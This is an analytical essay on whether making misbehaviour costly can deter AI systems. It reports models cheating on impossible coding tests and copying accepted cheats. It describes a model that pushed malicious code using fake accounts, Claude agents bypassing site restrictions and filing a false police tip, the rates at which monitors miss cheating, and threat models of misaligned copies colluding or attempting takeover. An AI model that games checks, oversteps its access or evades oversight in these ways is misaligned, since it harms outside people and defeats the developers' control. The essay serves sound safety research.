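| Score for a detected cheat | Honest work averages 0 | Honest work averages 0.3 | Honest work averages 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| −1 | 50% | 35% | 5% |
| −9 | 10% | 7% | 1% |

If a detected cheat scores −1, a grader that catches 10% of cheats is enough to deter cheating on tasks the model does well, but far too weak to deter it on tasks the model mostly fails. A model has little to learn from tasks it already does well, so developers keep moving to harder ones, where cheating raises the expected score most.

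Using a harsh penalty to make up for weak detection also punishes honest work, because graders make mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of honest answers. With a penalty of −9, honest work that would have averaged 0.9 averages 0.70. With a penalty of −99, it averages −1.1, so a model would do better by handing in nothing and scoring 0. Postage puzzles caused the same problem for honest senders. Penalties can also teach a model to conceal its cheating, because training reinforces whatever the grader fails to catch.

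### What the trained model keeps

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that we shouldn't assume a model trained for high scores wants high scores. A model of limited size can't represent the ideal solution exactly, developers train it on a limited set of examples, and training stops before it finds the best version available. The model therefore ends up with habits that did well in training. In one of their examples, a program that learned to recognize insects from natural photographs had come to associate leaves with insects, so it could fail when an insect appeared against another background.

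Cheating can be one of those habits. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two downloadable models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on programming tasks that allowed cheating. Both reliably learned to cheat, and they also cheated in test environments quite different from the training ones. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Neither model became egregiously misaligned, so a model can pick up this habit without becoming harmful in general.

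Once training is over, a low score doesn't change the model. It has no income to lose when someone rejects its work and no savings to run out of. It may have a limit on the number of steps it can take, and it may be able to stop and report a problem, which is its closest equivalent to taking another job. Otherwise, people can influence it mainly through the instructions and other text they give it, or by closing the exploit. Several experiments since 2025 have compared these approaches.

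### Tasks that nobody can do honestly

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing collections and changed the tests to contradict the written descriptions. A test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. They told the models to follow the description, so any program that passed must have cheated. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, or redefined equality so that every comparison came out true.

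GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks built from large, realistic software projects and 2.9% of comparable tasks built from short, self-contained problems. More capable models generally cheated more on the realistic tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The models in the study are now more than a year old, so the comparisons between conditions are more useful than the rates, which are weak evidence about current models.

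| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%; o3 fell from above 85% to 33% |
| Stricter instructions, realistic projects | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%; Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 55% to 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%; o3 fell from 49% to 12%; much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Several tries with feedback instead of one | Average over all models rose from 33% to 38% |
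| Hidden tests | Fell to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, possible tasks |

The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Under these instructions, GPT-5 cheated less on the short problems. This is very unlike a profit-seeking spammer, who wouldn't stop because a website asked. Part of the drop may come from ambiguity, though. One of the looser instructions told the model to "pass all tests," so a model that cheated to pass them was following part of its instructions.

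The option to ask for a human gives the models a better alternative to cheating. Without it, they had to keep submitting programs for a task they couldn't do. Companies that pay for reports of security flaws similarly give hackers an alternative to exploiting them.

Making the tests read-only is a small-scale example of displacement. It stopped models from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but they could still write code that recognized a particular test. Hiding the tests blocked both methods but also hurt the models' honest work.

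Zhong and colleagues also tested language models as monitors, which caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems and 42–65% on the realistic projects. In the illustration above, with a score of −1 for a detected cheat, catching 42% would be enough to deter cheating if honest work averaged 0.3, but not if it averaged 0. Even the favorable case may be too optimistic, because nobody had trained the cheating models against these monitors. Such training would reinforce the cheats that the monitors missed.

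### Copying a rejected cheat

The comparison with spammers suggests that a cheat should stop spreading once others see that it doesn't work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents worked on *ImpossibleBench* problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most experiments, an agent could open a record of programs its teammates had submitted.

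Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", 59 still cheated. In another experiment, agents read in the record that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

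The setup explains some of these apparent failures of deterrence. In the experiments with automatic labels, the system accepted any program that passed the visible tests and rejected the rest. An honest program fails the faulty test, so the system rejected it too, and an agent that wanted acceptance lost nothing by copying a rejected cheat. In the audit experiment, the penalty fell on a teammate, and the copying agent had no score or income of its own to lose.

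Agents can also copy a cheat in the record instead of inventing one. But having a method to copy doesn't fully explain the effect, since agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record described it as accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read a sentence saying that programs passing the visible tests are accepted, 30 cheated without having seen a cheat. Vaid thinks the agents treated acceptance as permission. Agents often gave acceptance as their reason, though a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced it.

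Warnings worked better than rejections if they came early. In a setup where the record had no labels, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when an honest agent posted in the team chat that the test was faulty and repeated the rule. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In networks of 256 agents where each could see the work of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A spammer mainly learns about profit from a rival's success, but a neighbor's success seems to have changed what these agents considered allowed.

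These findings generalize only so far, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied about 80% of the agents. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since Hu and colleagues had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

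A threat of punishment also failed to stop some agents at Google DeepMind from cheating. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them that the system would detect any cheating and give it zero credit. Successful submissions went into a library that all the agents could read. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cheating began when the agents reached harder, unsolved conjectures.

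In the illustration, the threat should be weakest there. Zero credit is a penalty for an agent that could otherwise earn credit, but an agent that can't prove the conjecture will get zero anyway, so the threat deters it only if detection is certain. The researchers hadn't set out to test this and had no comparison group with another penalty. The agents may also have cheated more on harder problems because they spent longer on them.

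### Models that work around restrictions

In the summer of 2026, an AI model's cheating on a test affected people outside the test. AISI was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and AISI had turned off its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This caused no real-world harm.

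AISI had configured the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reports that AISI thought this had pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid tricking people, because it believed that models with safety training didn't need the instruction. According to The Record, AISI said its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree."

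Honest work could not succeed in the AISI test or the *ImpossibleBench* tasks, and it had almost no chance on the unsolved conjectures. These experiments therefore show how models behave when the outside option, honest work, is worth almost nothing, and they probably overstate how often models cheat on tasks they can do. But people will give AI agents impossible tasks by accident, just as AISI did.

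*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. If a model can convince itself that no one is at risk, increasing the harm an attack would do won't reliably deter it.

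Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement would be good news if it came from better training, but it might not carry over to real work if the models were mainly noticing that they were being tested.

Mythos 5 seems to have been pursuing only the answer. In a report on separate incidents involving its models, Anthropic says the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercise, sometimes tried to quit, and never tried to hide evidence of their actions. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it wasn't in a simulation, the model still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

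IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports less dramatic cases from Anthropic's own tests and internal use, in which Claude exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it shouldn't have, and got around restrictions to reach public data. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic judged these incidents less severe than earlier ones. A person who finds a web page blocked during a routine errand will often give up because the errand isn't worth another hour, but another attempt by an AI agent costs only a few cents, which someone else pays. Without a count of how often Claude met a restriction and stopped, we can't tell how often it tries to get around one.

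Both organizations responded with the older approach of closing exploits, rather than trying to make misbehavior more expensive. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. AISI improved its containment and monitoring, and says that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Closing exploits is practical in a laboratory because the defender controls the whole environment.

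### Whether an optimizer is an adversary

Researchers disagree about how far developers should treat an AI as an opponent. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* argues that an AI can find the flaws in a measure without being hostile, just by searching hard for high scores. The argument builds on the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency for the option with the highest estimated value to be overestimated.

In Arbital's example, five options are each worth $10, with estimates typically off by about $2, and five others each lose $20, with estimates typically off by about $100. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate has about a 90% chance of picking a bad one, because the largest overestimates are among the bad options. They lose about $17 on average, compared with $5 for someone who picks at random. This happens even though the estimates are unbiased and nobody is trying to cheat. Adding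 more options makes the problem worse, because there are more chances of a huge error.

Goodhart's Curse is the same effect in an AI that optimizes a proxy. The AI tends to pick options that the proxy overrates relative to what people actually want, and a more capable AI can search more possibilities and find smaller flaws in the proxy. If this is right, a developer can't rely on an exploit being too obscure for the AI to find. But Arbital concedes that nobody has convincingly worked out when the curse applies. When the score is the goal plus bell-curve noise, as in the earlier example of page scores, picking the highest score is still the best way to get a good result.

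*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies the same concern to AI systems that help to train other AI systems. If one model scores another, training partly teaches the second to exploit the first's mistakes. The essay notes that the "adversary" might be just a fairly stupid training procedure. According to the essay, attack costs are also unlikely to protect the scoring model. Serious flaws in major operating systems are now too hard for most attackers to find, but AI systems are often alarmingly easy to fool. FAR.AI researchers trained a program that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo, and training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

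The essay would still count the problem as solved if attackers could trick an AI into giving them 10% more in a trade, as long as nobody could use such tricks to cause a catastrophe. That 10% would be a residual loss in the sense used for card fraud. In 2023 the essay put the chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society at 20%, and the chance that nobody ever solves it at 35%.

Critics of the adversarial view reply that it confuses two kinds of AI. One programming assistant might want its programs to pass the tests, while another wants them to work, though both have an imperfect idea of what a working program is. Only the first has a reason to look for flaws in the tests to exploit. Exploiting a flaw wouldn't give the second a working program, and it would want to know about the flaw in order to fix it. On this view, a developer who has built an AI that searches for ways to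 beat its own checks has already made the serious mistake, and adding stronger checks makes two parts of one system work against each other.

Defenders of the adversarial view answer that a system planning by comparing many possible actions will still pick the ones it overrates. They add that after training it may meet situations where its idea of a working program is wrong in new ways. The critics accept that such errors happen but say that making an error is different from searching for one. For example, a person can choose a bad restaurant without looking for the one that would best fool them.

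Both sides can be right, because they are mostly describing different things. Training software selects whatever the grader overrates, so it is sensible to treat it as a tireless attacker. The experiments suggest that trained models vary in whether they keep searching for what the grader overrates. Stricter instructions nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on short problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. But Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project to finish an exercise.

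Maier and colleagues, who doubt that training produces a perfect score-seeker, don't find this reassuring. They argue that nobody can tell in advance how much optimization a proxy can take before it fails, and they want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. In attacker economics, that would be a cap on the attacker's budget. An AI developer could impose one because it decides how many attempts a training run gets, whereas a mail provider has no control over how many emails spammers send. But the developer earns money from more capable models, so it has a strong reason to keep raising the number of attempts.

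## Whether an AI with its own aims could be deterred by cost

The models in those experiments mostly cheated to finish an assigned task. Many AI safety researchers worry more about a capable agent that plans over months toward goals its developers never intended and breaks rules when that helps. Such an agent is still hypothetical, so the evidence consists of arguments and a few small experiments. It would resemble a spammer more than a training process does, because it would compare its options and could conclude that an attack isn't worth trying.

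Suppose the agent can comply, or can break the rules to get something, which might be extra computing power or control of the company that built it. Complying is worth $V_C$ to it, winning is worth $V_W$, and getting caught is worth $V_F$. These values stand only for how strongly each outcome weighs in its choices. If its chance of success is $p$, breaking the rules is worth $pV_W + (1-p)V_F$ on average, which is more than complying if

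$$p > \frac{V_C - V_F}{V_W - V_F}$$

If winning is worth 1 to the agent and getting caught is worth 0, the agent acts whenever its chance of success is higher than the value of complying, which corresponds to a criminal's outside option. If complying is worth a millionth, any chance better than one in a million is enough, but if it is worth 0.9, the chance has to exceed 90%.

The agent may also dislike what it would have to do to win. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* compares this to a person who wants the money in a bank but won't steal it. Suppose winning is worth 1, failing 0, and complying 0.1. If the agent dislikes the necessary lying enough to take 0.5 off the value of winning, it needs a 20% chance of winning, instead of 10%, to be willing to try.

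The argument that cost-based defense would hold against such an agent rests on five premises:

1. The agent's gain from breaking the rules is finite.
2. Breaking them costs it something.
3. Complying leaves it something it values.
4. It deals with the defender repeatedly.
5. The defender can absorb the failures that still happen.

If all five are true, developers can leave some exploits open, because the agent will pass up most of them and the developers can recover from the rest.

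### A finite gain can still be too large

Herley thought it obvious that an attacker's gain is never infinite. An AI's gain would be finite too, since even a galaxy holds a finite amount of matter. But the decision rule depends on a ratio, and a large enough finite prize can make that ratio tiny. Suppose the agent values money in proportion to the amount and could win $100 trillion. A payment of $100 million for complying is worth a millionth of that, so the agent would try for the prize at any chance of success better than one in a million. For the defender, this is almost as bad as an infinite gain, which no cost could outweigh.

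The premise helps only if the value of more resources levels off, as it does for most people, who value their second million dollars less than their first. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes training AI systems to have preferences like this. Its running example is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

where $w$ is the agent's wealth in dollars and $u$ is how much it values that wealth. A wealth of $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and owning the universe is worth almost exactly 1.

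Suppose this agent thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. Rebellion is worth 0.50 to the agent. A promised $394 is worth about 0.51 × 0.98, which is very slightly more than 0.50 before rounding, so the agent cooperates. An agent that valued wealth in proportion to the amount would cooperate only if promised more than 98% of the universe.

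If the agent discounts future income by 10% a year, $394 is worth about 10 cents a day, or roughly 0.1% of what AI companies charge for the work of their best models. An agent 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable for very valuable work. Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because an extremely risk-averse agent would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of receiving $394.

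One objection to training models to be risk-averse is that nobody can train a model on real chances to take over the world. According to *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize*, capable models may also recognize pretend gambles, so developers might have to offer real but small ones and hope that the caution carries over. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested whether caution carries over by training Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, to choose cautiously when little was at stake, then giving it gambles with astronomical stakes. Forethought describes the carry-over as substantial but imperfect.

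This evidence is encouraging but weak. A model that small presumably has no long-term plans to protect, while an agent with ambitious aims might choose cautiously in training only to keep training from changing it.

Forethought replies that risk aversion is easier to train than good intentions. Developers can calculate the right choice in every gamble, but they often can't tell whether a million lines of code do what someone asked for. The training also doesn't have to give the model the right goal, because an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples are equally easy to pay off if both are cautious about losing what they have. Forethought therefore presents risk aversion as a backup that can still provide some protection if developers fail to instill good intentions.

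### Something to lose

By default, a misaligned AI might have very little to lose. If it openly worked toward its own aims, its developers would soon modify it or shut it down. If it complied, it might get no closer to those aims, and the developers would retire it anyway when the next model was ready. $V_C$ and $V_F$ are then almost equal, so nearly any chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile for the AI. Pill sellers, by contrast, had an income to protect, so the threat of closing their bank accounts worked on them.

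An AI might be deterred if it cares about several things and can get most of them by complying. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip repeatedly, but it would mean a month away from home, so they stay. The essay suggests that the classic arguments for AI takeover assume the AI would give up almost nothing by taking over, so even a slight preference for more control would be enough to motivate it.

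A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guessed instead that such an AI would value its best peaceful option at "very close to zero", because its values would have almost no overlap with ours. Nobody can settle this by argument, since it depends on what goals training produces. But developers can try to make complying more valuable to the AI by paying it to comply.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal from an AI safety nonprofit, considers misaligned AIs with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect a more capable model to replace it, probably one with different aims. It could hope that its successor will take over and reward it, but it can negotiate with humans now and can't negotiate with a model that doesn't exist yet. The proposal compares the AI to a resident of a besieged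 city who considers betraying the city in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful.

The deal would go roughly like this:

1. The developer donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests.
2. In return, the AI reveals how it is misaligned, does honest work on safety research and reports security flaws it knows about.
3. Most of the money stays in escrow until better tools let people check whether the AI kept its side.
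4. The AI and the trustees then spend the money on anything harmless, such as a cause the AI favors or computing time to think.

How much it would take to buy off an AI depends heavily on its preferences. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* pointed out that AIs whose preferences level off as they gain resources could be bought off with a tiny share of all future resources. An AI whose preferences don't level off would want a share in proportion to its chance of winning, and no company can promise that.

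In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that legal rights could serve the same purpose as a private deal with an AI. They describe the default relationship between humans and a powerful misaligned AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. They propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring basic lawsuits for harm. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and both would have something to lose from a fight. In a summary for LawAI, a research institute, they point out that the law already gives such rights to corporations and nation-states.

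An AI with property rights may keep getting richer, and one that is good at business could become too powerful to deter while the law protected it. Forethought expects this to be less of a problem with risk-averse AIs, because they would be reluctant to make risky investments. That reasoning doesn't apply to AIs that aren't risk-averse, which Salib and Goldstein's proposal also has to cover.

### Promises an AI could believe

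A promised payment influences an agent's choice only to the extent that the agent expects to receive it. In Forethought's example, an agent certain of receiving a promised $800 would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. If the agent thought the promise had a 60% chance of being kept, the threshold would fall to just under 60%. Raising the offer to $8 million would hardly raise that threshold, because $800 is already worth almost as much to the agent as any larger sum.

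Humans are badly placed to earn that trust. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that humans control much of what an AI sees, so it can't easily tell a real offer from a test. Developers also have good reasons to use false information in tests. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* aims to let companies keep some of their communication trustworthy. Redwood Research suggests a marker that only the company can produce, along with a norm that the company never lies when using it.

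An AI that believes the offer may still doubt that it could keep the money. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* imagines that a company opens a bank account for an AI and gives it the password. Because the AI isn't a legal person, it couldn't go to court if someone took the money back. It might also notice that the company has no authority to make promises on behalf of a government, or of humanity fifty years from now. The post therefore favors small payments that the AI can verify quickly and that nobody can easily reverse, which would also start to build a track record.

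Humans, in turn, can't always check what they have bought. If an AI demonstrates that it is misaligned, they can confirm it at once. But they may need years to judge its safety research, and they may never be sure that it has given up on taking over. Forethought proposes paying for such work later. If payment came five years after the work, the $394 in the example would have to rise to about $633. The AI would also have to believe that people will eventually be able to judge the work and will still honor the deal.

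Someone other than the developer might also try to bribe the agent. Forethought argues that a risk-averse AI would be hard to bribe, because it cares more about whether a payer is reliable than about the size of the bribe. It would choose a 51% chance of $394 from its developer over a 50% chance of the universe from a stranger. The same preference for reliability would weaken a developer's own offers if the developer were known for making fake ones.

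### Wants that are cheap to satisfy

Some misaligned AIs might want things that developers could provide with almost no resources, such as high scores from a grader. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants to hunger. A hungry person may lie or steal to eat, and society deals with this mostly by making sure that people can eat without stealing. The paper proposes giving the AI nearly all of these things as long as the developers don't catch it undermining their control.

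The AI should then cooperate unless its chance of success exceeds the share of its wants that the developers satisfy, multiplied by its confidence that they will keep doing so. If the developers satisfy 99% of its wants and it is 80% confident that they will continue, the threshold is about 79%.

To find out what the AI wants, developers could offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, then raise the payment until the AI was indifferent. The proposal's author tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, offering a $50 charity donation, plus $5 for doing the task well, against a 90% chance of something else. Claude mostly denied having hidden wants of this kind, and the author donated the money anyway. Claude may have been telling the truth, or it may have been reluctant to admit to wants that people could disapprove of.

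A deeper problem is that satisfying one of an AI's desires can leave a worse one driving its behavior. Suppose nine-tenths of an AI's unwanted motivation is a desire for high scores and one-tenth is a desire for power. Once it has high scores, its remaining unwanted motivation is mostly the desire for power. Giving it high scores would then falsely reassure the developers, although the AI would still risk losing those scores if they caught it misbehaving.

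Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes making this less likely by deliberately giving the AI a desire that is easy to satisfy. The name refers to a dam's spillway, which carries off excess water that would otherwise pour over the top and wear the dam away. The hope is that if a flawed score rewards cheating during training, it will strengthen a harmless desire for high scores instead of something more dangerous, and that developers can satisfy this desire later.

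All these proposals depend on knowing roughly what the AI wants. Fraud investigators can assume that spammers want money, but developers would have to choose incentives without being sure what an AI values. Whether an agent attacks also depends on its own estimate of its chances, which may be too high. Current models often take on problems that are too ambitious for them, and an overconfident agent would attack even when attacking was a mistake by its own standards.

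### Dealing with the same agent again

A seller who cheats a regular customer loses the customer's future business. Suppose the agent receives something worth $w$ each month for as long as it complies, and has a chance $\delta$ of still being in service the following month. Breaking the rules would bring a one-time gain of $g$ and end the arrangement. The agent does better by complying if

$$\frac{w}{1-\delta} > g$$

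If $w$ is 10 and $g$ is 50, the arrangement is worth 100 to an agent with a 90% chance of lasting another month, so it complies, but only 20 to an agent with a 50% chance, which doesn't. AI companies replace their models often, so the premise may fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's aims. A payment that outlasts the model, like the money held by the foundation, would help.

Deterrence also depends on repeated dealings, which a successful takeover would end. An AI whose abilities are growing, or that expects more capable AIs to arrive, may do best to cooperate for now. In an online discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, one critic argued that cautious AIs might do nothing, or accept deals, until AIs took over. The reply was that people could get a lot from a cautious AI in the meantime, including evidence of misalignment and help in building a fully aligned successor.

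Whether there would be enough time for a deal depends on how fast AI improves. If a model went quickly from harmless to unstoppable, a deal would never be both necessary and useful.

### When one failure is too many

Much of the harm a misaligned agent might do is recoverable. If it uses computing power without permission or fakes a result, a company can treat the harm as residual loss, much as banks treat card fraud. A takeover is different because nobody would be left able to learn from it.

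Deterrence also changes which attempts happen. Suppose an agent gets a chance to break out every month. For 23 months the chance of success is 0.1%, and in the 24th it is 95%. An agent that values complying at a millionth of the value of a successful breakout would try in the first month. It would almost certainly fail, and its developers would learn what they had built. An agent that values complying at 0.9 of a successful breakout would comply for 23 months and then try in the 24th. Deterrence first removes the attempts least likely to succeed, and defenders learn from those attempts, just as spam filters improve because spammers keep failing in large numbers.

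The critic in the *Risk-averse AIs* discussion similarly argued that people would take a failed takeover attempt far more seriously than complicated evidence from a deal. The reply was that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was worth taking, which meant more than 1% with illustrative numbers, and that this is a large risk to run for the sake of a warning. Both points seem partly right. Paying the agent in the example gives the developers two years, and the value of that time depends on whether they use it to make sure the 95% chance never comes.

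The premise that defenders can absorb failures holds for most kinds of rule-breaking but not for the worst kind. Developers still have to find and close the routes to that kind, as they would if the agent had nothing to lose.

### Copies with a shared aim

Spammers compete with one another for victims and money mules. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and if they all have the same aim, one copy's success is a success for all. The copies would have no reason to outbid one another for a scarce resource, and a copy that found a good exploit would lose nothing if the other copies knew of it.

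Shared aims also make it much harder to punish anyone. Suppose 10,000 copies serve the same aim, and their compliance together is worth 0.9. If a copy breaks a rule and the developer shuts down only that copy, the aim loses one ten-thousandth of 0.9 and keeps 0.89991. The decision rule becomes

$$p > \frac{0.9 - 0.89991}{1 - 0.89991} \approx 0.0009$$

The copy will now act on a chance of about 0.09%, whereas a single agent would have required 90%. A soldier may take a similar risk for an army, but soldiers usually care about surviving, and the copy may not. To restore the 90% threshold, the developer would have to withdraw every copy whenever it caught one. Carrying out that threat would be expensive for a company that depends on the model for its income, and the copies might doubt that the company would do it.

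We don't know how much copies of an AI would care about one another, so Forethought considers both extremes. If each copy values payments to the others as much as payments to itself, paying one copy 10 cents a day is enough for all of them. If copies care only about themselves, paying 100,000 of them would cost $10,000 a day. Forethought recommends paying them all because it's cheap. For the less cautious agent that needs $1,000 a day, that would cost $100 million a day, and a developer would do better to run fewer copies.

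Copies could also pool their risks, which might undo the caution that developers had trained into them. Most people would hesitate over a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. Many would accept 100 such tosses together, because the average gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money is less than 1 in 2,000. A hundred copies could reason the same way. Forethought chose its formula partly because an agent that follows it exactly also turns down the 100 tosses, but real models would follow it only roughly.

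Costs can also work on a population of AIs without changing any copy's mind. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) has a mathematical model in which AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned AIs leave a share $x_a$ of their resources to humans, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability $q$ and take away a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. The misaligned variants spread only if

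$$\sigma q < x_a$$

Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 10% of what they have. If monitors catch 40% of misaligned variants and take half of what each one has, misaligned variants lose 20% on average. Because this is more than aligned AIs give up, misaligned variants gradually die out, whether or not they care about the loss.

The result changes if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report anyone. In this example, once more than half of the AIs are misaligned, the average loss falls below 10% and the misaligned variants take over the population. The model isn't based on data, and the tipping point depends on its assumptions, but it suggests that this kind of enforcement has to start while misaligned AIs are rare.

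### Agents that need money and machines

An agent that works outside its developer's systems needs many of the same things as a criminal. It has to run on specialized chips, which the hijacked home computers in a botnet mostly lack. It needs money to rent these chips and accounts to hold the money, so cloud companies and banks can act as bottlenecks. At the median cost in the UK government's hacking tests, running one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra nonstop would cost about $96,000 a year, and running a thousand would cost about $96 million. The agent would have to pay for them before it had achieved anything.

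This supports the premise that breaking the rules is costly, whatever the agent ultimately wants. Someone who wants revenge doesn't need to turn access into money, but an agent that has to keep itself running does. Defenders could also close a fraudulent account without knowing the agent's goals, or even that it was an AI.

The costs are less of an obstacle if the agent can earn money. Running one copy would cost about $260 a day, which a capable agent could plausibly make by honest work. But it has no legal identity with which to sign a contract or open a bank account in its own name. Proposals to give AIs legal rights would remove that obstacle but create another. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", legal entities through which groups of AI agents could own assets and trade. The assets would be visible, and courts could confiscate them or dissolve the entity. According to the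 paper, misaligned agents would seek resources anyway, and without A-corps they would acquire them less visibly. A-corps that profited from trade would also have a reason to help stop rogue AIs.

Bottlenecks matter much less for an agent that its developers or customers have already deployed. It runs on their chips, and they may have given it access to their accounts. Forethought expects future AIs to run companies and advise world leaders, so it argues that a wage of 10 cents a day would add little to their power. But by the same reasoning, the cost of computing would do little to hold them back, because someone else would be paying it.
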